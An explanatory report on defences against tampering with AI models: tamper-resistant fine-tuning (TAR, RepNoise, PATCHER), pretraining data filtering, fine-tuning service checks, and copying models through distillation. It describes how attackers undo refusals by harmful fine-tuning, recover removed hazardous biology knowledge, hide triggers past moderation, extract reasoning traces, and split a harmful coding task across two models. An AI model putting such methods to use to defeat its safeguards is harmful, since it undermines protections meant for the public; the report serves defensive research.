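Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the attacker's fine-tuning fail. Their method, TAR, works on two levels. An inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on restricted material. An outer loop then changes the original model so that such attacks achieve less. The developer solves

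min over θ of [λ × *L*(resist, attack(θ)) + *L*(retain, θ)],

where θ is the weights to be released and attack(θ) is the weights after simulated fine-tuning. The first loss is low if the attacked copy is still uncertain about the restricted subject, and the second is low if the original model still performs well on everything else. For biology, the team took these steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
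2. Fine-tune a copy for 64 steps on text an attacker might use.
3. Compute how the copy's weights would have to change to make it more uncertain about hazardous biology.
4. Apply that change to the original weights, along with a change that protects the retain set.
5. Return to step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, because working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take a lot of computation. If the attack moves a weight from 2.0 to 5.0, and the copy would be more uncertain at 4.9, TAR changes the original weight to 1.9, on the assumption that the next attack will end near 4.9.

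The choice of loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss on the attacker's text, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the model eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

They then attacked Llama 3 8B models in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy after these attacks. The last column gives accuracy on exam subjects outside the restricted field, before any attack.

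| Hazardous field | Original model | RMU unlearning, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

In 2024, TAR resisted fine-tuning much better than any earlier method had, but it caused a lot of collateral damage. It was also less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attackers got harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary model trained to refuse.

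### Noise and self-destruction

Representation noising, or RepNoise, pushes a model's internal vectors for harmful questions towards random noise at every layer. Its designers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

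Other methods try to make a model a poor starting point for harmful training. Tamirisa and colleagues trace this idea to a 2023 paper on "self-destructing models", which used simulated attacks to stop small language models from learning a harmful task. SOPHON, a method for "non-fine-tunable learning", extended the idea to small image classifiers and image generators.

Some newer defences allow harmful fine-tuning but are meant to make it ruin the model's general abilities. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes three, including CTRAP and SDD. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to output only an error message. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this training also damages its ability to follow instructions.

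SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposing directions. If *a* is the gradient on harmful text and *b* is the gradient on ordinary tasks, a training step on harmful text changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about −η(*a*·*b*), where η is the learning rate. With *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.1, that loss rises by about 0.08. But both gradients change as the weights move, so they may not stay opposed.

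### How small changes to the tests reversed the results

Qi and colleagues repeated the published attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models. The original RepNoise test used the training examples in a fixed order. When they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the worst run at two of the three learning rates made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that try to recover hazardous biology knowledge. In the original tests, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. The best of five new runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, and an attacker can also repeat an attack and keep the best result.

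Both defences also held up worse when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program instead of the designers' own. Some attacks on TAR had failed because the loss rose sharply in the first few steps. A different learning-rate schedule largely prevented this, so TAR may have worked more by destabilising the attacker's training than by removing knowledge. The testers also raised the accuracy of an early TAR biology model from about 25% to more than 45% without any training, by using the usual chat format and reading its full answers. A revised version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

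The clearest evidence that the knowledge had survived came from fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on TAR's own retain set largely restored the TAR model's score on hazardous biology, and training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers.

Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. By their count, 20 of the 28 biology attacks in TAR's evaluation were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. If 25 attacks leave accuracy at 27% and one raises it to 65%, the average is only 28.5%, but an attacker needs only the one that works. They suggest limiting claims as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of tools for 15 minutes.

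### Tests and defences in 2026

Tests on many more models support this criticism. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters with nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination and kept the most harmful result that lowered general ability by no more than 10%. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by how fully a model answered harmful requests, exceeded 0.74 for every model, including five with special defences. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model it protected scored only about 18% on a general exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Smaller searches on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave no sign that larger models resist tampering better.

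Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to each of four models and fine-tuned each combination at three learning rates, for 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale. At the highest learning rate, the six defended Llama 3.1 models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one.

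The one partial exception was the defence VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the model Zephyr at every learning rate. However, the defended model started with a general accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% without the defence. Some other attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Each combination had a single run, and none of the six defences was of the RepNoise type.

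In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also test models throughout the attack. Every 100 steps, they multiply a model's error rate on hazardous biology by its accuracy on general tests, then combine these products into one score for the run. TAR came last of eleven models. Its average error rate on hazardous biology was about 92%, higher than the 75% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model was probably often failing to give a valid answer, as Hossain and colleagues also found on their general exam.

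All but one of these results concern refusals. A defence might be better at blocking access to knowledge that unlearning has partly removed, but the results for TAR give little reason to expect this.

#### Simulating longer attacks

One response is to train against a stronger attacker. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which simulates a 300-step attack and records how far it moves the weights, as a shift δ. For the next 1,000 steps, the developer trains the model to minimise

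0.5 × *L*(safe answers, θ + δ) + 0.5 × *L*(safe answers, θ),

so that it gives safe answers both with and without the shift. Fifteen rounds need 4,500 simulated attack steps. Simulating a new attack for every defensive step would need 4.5 million.

A 2,000-step attack on a model of 1.5 billion parameters produced harmful answers to 18% of the requests in one test, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. But the attacker's examples came from the same collection as those in the simulated attacks. With examples from a second collection, the figures were 37% and 70%, and with a third they were 71% and 76%. The defence also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The main attack used 200 harmful examples, whereas Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 against older defences.

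Methods that work by slowing training may have a deeper limit. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) links training speed to the spectrum of the weight matrices, meaning how strongly they stretch vectors in different directions. For example, if a loss curves 100 times more sharply along one direction than another, the learning rate has to be small enough for the sharper one, and the error along the other may shrink by only 2% per step. The researchers' method, SpecDef, provably slows ordinary fine-tuning. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore the speed by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only linearly. This limit covers a broad class of defences, including SpecDef.

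### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data avoids having to hide knowledge already in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, in two stages, biology that could help someone make a weapon. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 relevant papers, and a simple program searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two terms, about 91% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then review the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

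The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more high-quality and specialised text. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the final stage. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where it used the classifier and removed 5.0%. The team replaced the removed text with other text, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

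O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. On hazardous biology, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to choose an answer by completing a sentence. They kept some ability on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, a post-training method, lowered scores further.

Fine-tuning reversed that ranking. The filtered models resisted it for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards did. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which undid circuit breaking, did not change their scores on hazardous biology. From the example with 1,000 facts, we would expect this result for knowledge that a model never learned.

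#### Other filtering experiments

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar but weaker effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

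Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, reaching a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine for the largest models. That figure is for pretraining, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much fine-tuning to restore the ability.

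Companies disclose little about their own filtering. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weights model that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data. Stella Biderman, who helped lead the work on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the leading companies could easily afford such filtering but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do it.

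#### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An agent that can search the web might therefore regain much of what filtering removed, if the information is public.

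Circuit breaking worked better here because it also disrupted how the model processed hazardous text in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection against the attacks when each was used separately, but no combination held up when the model was fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for restricting knowledge than for restricting behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this is because models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but need no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

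### Fine-tuning services

A provider that hosts fine-tuning keeps the weights and can add checks before, during and after a customer's training. The obvious first step is to screen the customer's data, but the screen has to be very accurate. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to make a model answer harmful requests. If a customer uploads 10,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, a screen that catches 90% of the harmful ones still lets ten through, though the harmless examples would dilute their effect.

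Hossain and colleagues also cite attacks designed to pass moderation, including some that tie harmful behaviour to a hidden trigger. In their own tests, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, so screening for harmful content cannot prevent such accidental damage.

The provider can test the tuned model for such damage before serving it. These tests should include the forget set as well as harmful requests, since a customer's training could restore an unlearned capability. A test without the hidden trigger would miss behaviour that depends on it, so the provider still needs to monitor the model in use. The provider can also mix examples of safe behaviour into the training, and afterwards retrain the model or edit its weights to repair the damage.

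As another safeguard, the provider can limit which parameters the customer's data updates. Many services could train only an adapter, which makes the change easy to undo but does little to protect refusals. In *TamperBench*, harmful fine-tuning through an adapter produced an average harmfulness of 0.81, almost the same as the 0.82 from updating every parameter. Freezing parameters makes more sense for a removable module. If the provider keeps the virology module off and frozen, the model has to learn virology from the customer's data using its other parameters. GRAM's fine-tuning test is the closest evidence that this is hard, but it used only half a million tokens per field.

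Limits on the amount of training could make some weak defences useful. Hossain and colleagues tried a mild attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data. After they tuned the Booster defence for this attack, it lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Neither version withstood a full-strength attack. A provider can enforce such a limit, but the developer of an open model can't. Many legitimate customers would also need more than 64 steps.

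### How to read a claim of robustness

The number of steps says little by itself, because the amount of text in each step varies. These are the main attacks on four defences, with one of the three repeated attacks standing for TAR:

| Defence | Steps | Examples or passages per step | Total, counting repeats | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful |
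| Six earlier defences | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 | 9,000 harmful examples |
| TAR | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | Biology text from the forget set |
| Data filtering | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 | 24,453 biology papers |

Repeated text adds no new facts. The attack on the filtered models used 300 million tokens, but it went through the papers twice, so only about 150 million were distinct. A few hundred examples may be enough to undo a refusal, but an attacker who wants to teach a missing subject needs text that covers it. If the attacker trains the model on papers about the tested subject, the training may teach the capability again instead of eliciting it.

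A good test also varies the learning rate and repeats each attack with different random seeds, then reports the best result as well as the average. The RepNoise paper acknowledges that high learning rates could break the defence, so a test limited to lower rates would make it look stronger than it is. The test should also report the model's general ability throughout the attack, to show whether the defence has severely damaged the model and to avoid counting an attack as successful if it leaves the model unusable.

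Finally, an attack can be compared with learning the subject from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, based on roughly six operations per parameter for each training token. A single modern AI chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could finish it in only about nine hours. The original pretraining took about 1,800 times as much computation.

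O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since collecting it could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers in their test, but nobody has measured how much harder. An attacker can also start from a different open model, so even a perfect restriction adds little protection if an equally capable model is available without it.

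## Copying or rebuilding a restricted capability through queries

Someone with only query access can save a model's answers and train another model on them. They can also combine answers that the provider permits, perhaps with help from other models, or give a restricted model the information it lacks.

### Training a copy on a model's answers

An outsider can use distillation too, since training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher) takes nothing more than saved text. The student's training minimises

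−average of log *f*(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is a question, *y* is the teacher's answer, and *f* is the probability that the student gives to that answer. The account that asked the question appears nowhere in this formula. The provider's rules decide whether a virologist may receive *y*, but a student trained on the saved answer will give it to anyone. If the teacher's prompt contained a password, the training data can leave it out. Closing the virologist's account prevents further copying and has no effect on the student.

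Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the abilities of a model trained on another model's outputs depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computation is available for training. They also depend on what those outputs contain. When Lee and colleagues trained new networks on the outputs of a model with suppressed Korean, the networks learned almost no Korean. A restriction that keeps a capability out of the outputs therefore also limits copying by users without access to that capability, and the main risk comes from accounts that have access.

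Copying a model's general reasoning may also help reproduce its restricted capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distilling a frontier model (training a student model on its outputs) can help the student reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Better reasoning helps with nearly every task, so the student may improve at virology even if the frontier model withholds virology answers.

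### Copying campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report described much larger campaigns. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each company:

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
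|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

A joint advisory on large-scale distillation from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), makes similar accusations against six companies, which it says have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by early July and obtained the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models without breaking any encryption. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points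 out that the company offered no hard evidence. The developers also have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their models. Counting exchanges measures how much text a company collected but doesn't show how much its own model improved.

Most of the campaigns Anthropic describes sought coding, reasoning and tool use, which ordinary customers are allowed to use. Zhipu's campaign is the most relevant to restricted capabilities. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The safeguards seem to have protected Fable, but Zhipu could still collect cybersecurity training data from other models.

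Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos, which it reserves for vetted users. This is only weak evidence that vetting works, since a vetted user who copied answers slowly might go unnoticed. Authorised users can also unknowingly supply answers to a copier who has no account. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used transcripts bought from vendors. The transcripts came from people who had reached Claude through intermediaries that logged their conversations.

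### What a student gains from the teacher's reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises an experiment on coding and defensive security from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, even after both had some further reinforcement learning. This gives providers a reason to show only summaries.

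Hiding a model's reasoning traces doesn't fully prevent copying, because a separate model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from answers and summaries. Researchers tried this with 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, which cost about $173. After training on the reconstructed traces, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, up from 68.4%. Some of that gain may have come from the reconstructing model's own reasoning ability. None of these experiments measured how much a student learns about a restricted field, such as virology, per thousand answers.

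Providers have made exact reasoning traces harder to obtain. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong, because a summary can leave out the step that reveals the problem.

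### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that wants to show its model's reasoning can try to make the traces less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher chooses each token. The provider doesn't know which student model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

Let θ be the proxy's weights, *L*(θ) its loss on a task the provider wants to protect, and *f*(*t*) the probability it gives to token *t* as the next one. If the proxy trained on *t* for one small step, its loss on the task would change by about η*D*(*t*), where η is the learning rate and

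*D*(*t*) = ∇*L* · ∇log *f*(*t*).

A positive *D*(*t*) means that learning from this token would make the proxy worse at the task. Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be very slow. But *D*(*t*) is also the rate at which log *f*(*t*) changes as the weights move in the direction ∇*L*, so for a small ε,

*D*(*t*) ≈ [log *f*(*t*; θ + ε∇*L*) − log *f*(*t*; θ)] / ε.

The provider can compute ∇*L* in advance. Running the proxy twice, once with each set of weights, then gives *D* for the whole vocabulary. The teacher chooses each token with a probability proportional to

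*p*(*t*) × *e*^(λ*D*(*t*)),

where *p* is its usual probability and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher normally chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If *D* is −1 for the first word and 1 for the second, and λ is 0.5, their weights become 0.6 × *e*^(−0.5) = 0.36 and 0.4 × *e*^(0.5) = 0.66. The second word's probability rises from 40% to about 64%. A third word that normally has a probability of 0.1% would stay well below 1% even if its *D* were also 1, so the teacher still mostly writes plausible text.

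Honest users receive the altered text too. A higher λ pushes the teacher further from the words it would normally produce, which can lower its accuracy, and running the proxy adds computation for every token. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should measure the fluency and usability of the traces as well as the teacher's accuracy. Users who read the reasoning to check an answer get little use from a garbled explanation, even when the answer is correct.

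A copier may also be able to undo the effect. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the method at three strengths, using a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion, and found that the defense broke easily after the student was trained with reinforcement learning. This training rewards the student for correct answers, whatever it learned from the teacher's wording, so it can correct bad habits the student picked up from the traces.

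The copier might instead notice the altered traces and discard them. The US agencies say Chinese companies already run quality checks on what they collect to look for signs of such defences. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore proposes changing only a few influential parts of each trace, which should make the changes harder to detect.

### Rate limits and detection

A limit on each account's requests slows copying only if accounts are hard to get. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. An automated coding tool could plausibly make 850 in a day. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 requests per account per day, which would fit within almost any limit.

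To detect copying, providers look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts about one narrow ability, shared payment methods, or new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together, and it can ask the users of those accounts to verify their identity. Where an access tier is limited to a few vetted laboratories, a provider can also compare each laboratory's questions with its stated research. But someone copying a model's ability in a single restricted field may need far fewer answers than someone copying the whole model, and would be harder to spot.

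Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

These defences also affect legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers' false positive rate is under 0.1%, but adds that customers may have to pay for wrongly blocked requests. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifiers would wrongly block 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests.

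The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. Doing this to a legitimate researcher by mistake would be more harmful than blocking them, because they would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Combining answers from several models

A harmless answer can supply the hard part of a harmful task. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this on 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus could write good programs but refused to produce flawed ones. Weaker open models rarely refused but often couldn't write a program that worked. They therefore had Claude write a harmless program and an open model add the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw.

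| Open model | Success alone | Success alone, with the task divided | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Dividing the task helped little or not at all when a single open model did both parts, so most of the gain came from using two models. Jones and colleagues expect combinations to become more dangerous as both the weaker and the stronger models improve. Their results support this better for the weaker model than for the stronger one. Llama 2 70B succeeded 42.7% of the time with Opus and 39.0% of the time with Claude 3 Haiku, a much less capable model, and the difference is within sampling error. The tasks were synthetic, and no security experts checked the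 programs.

Claude's refusals failed to prevent misuse because Claude had its full programming ability and received only a harmless request. Removing a capability should work better when the hard part of a task lies in the restricted field. If a task requires advanced virology, a model with its virology module turned off can't do that part, and a weak open model probably can't either.

This protection disappears if the person can get virology answers from another account or another company's model. As with pooled outputs from two profiles, the provider has to consider everything a person can reach, including its own older models. In one biology case in Anthropic's September report, a researcher studying bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers blocked such work on stronger models. Anthropic judged that the two weaker models had given mainly clerical help.

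### Supplying or deriving the missing knowledge

A model can also acquire missing knowledge while responding to a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer hard biology questions when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper. A model with a search tool might find the abstract itself, and a model that reasons at length might work out some of what its training left out.

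When Roland and colleagues announced GRAM, their method for building removable modules, a reader asked whether it would remain useful once models could learn continually and derive any missing knowledge. They replied that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both methods would still help. If someone gives a hosted model a large amount of virology text, the provider can monitor the text and step in before the model produces dangerous instructions. The model also has to use computation to read perhaps millions of tokens of material that it would otherwise already know.

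The extra computation is unlikely to stop a determined opponent. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁸ operations to read 5 million tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. A chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could do this in about 42 minutes, though attention over such a long text would add time. Monitoring is a better defense, since millions of tokens of virology are easier to notice than one carefully worded question. But the provider then depends again on an outside filter, which someone who holds the weights can avoid.

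How much a model can derive probably depends on the field. It may find a software flaw by studying the program, but it can't reliably deduce the result of a laboratory experiment from general principles. Continual learning could be a bigger problem, because new knowledge would enter the weights. If a provider updated its shared model on every customer's conversations, the model everyone uses could gradually learn virology from a vetted virologist's work. The provider could avoid this by storing what the model learns from each principal in a separate adapter.

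The published tests of GRAM can't settle the question. As Roland and colleagues acknowledge, they measured only how well models predict text. A direct test would need a larger model that can follow instructions and reason. Researchers would ask it virology questions with the module on and off, and gradually increase the amount it could read and write before answering. For a given accuracy *a*, they could then calculate

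*R*(*a*) = (computation needed with the module off) / (computation needed with the module on).

If the model needs 2,000 tokens to reach 60% accuracy with the module on and 400,000 with it off, and each token costs the same, *R* is 200. If it never reaches 60% with the module off, the missing knowledge can't be rebuilt to that level within the budget tested. Researchers would need to run the test separately with reasoning alone, with supplied documents and with search, and include a model trained on filtered data for comparison. They would also need to repeat it at several model sizes because, if the reader's objection is right, *R* will fall towards 1 as models become more capable.
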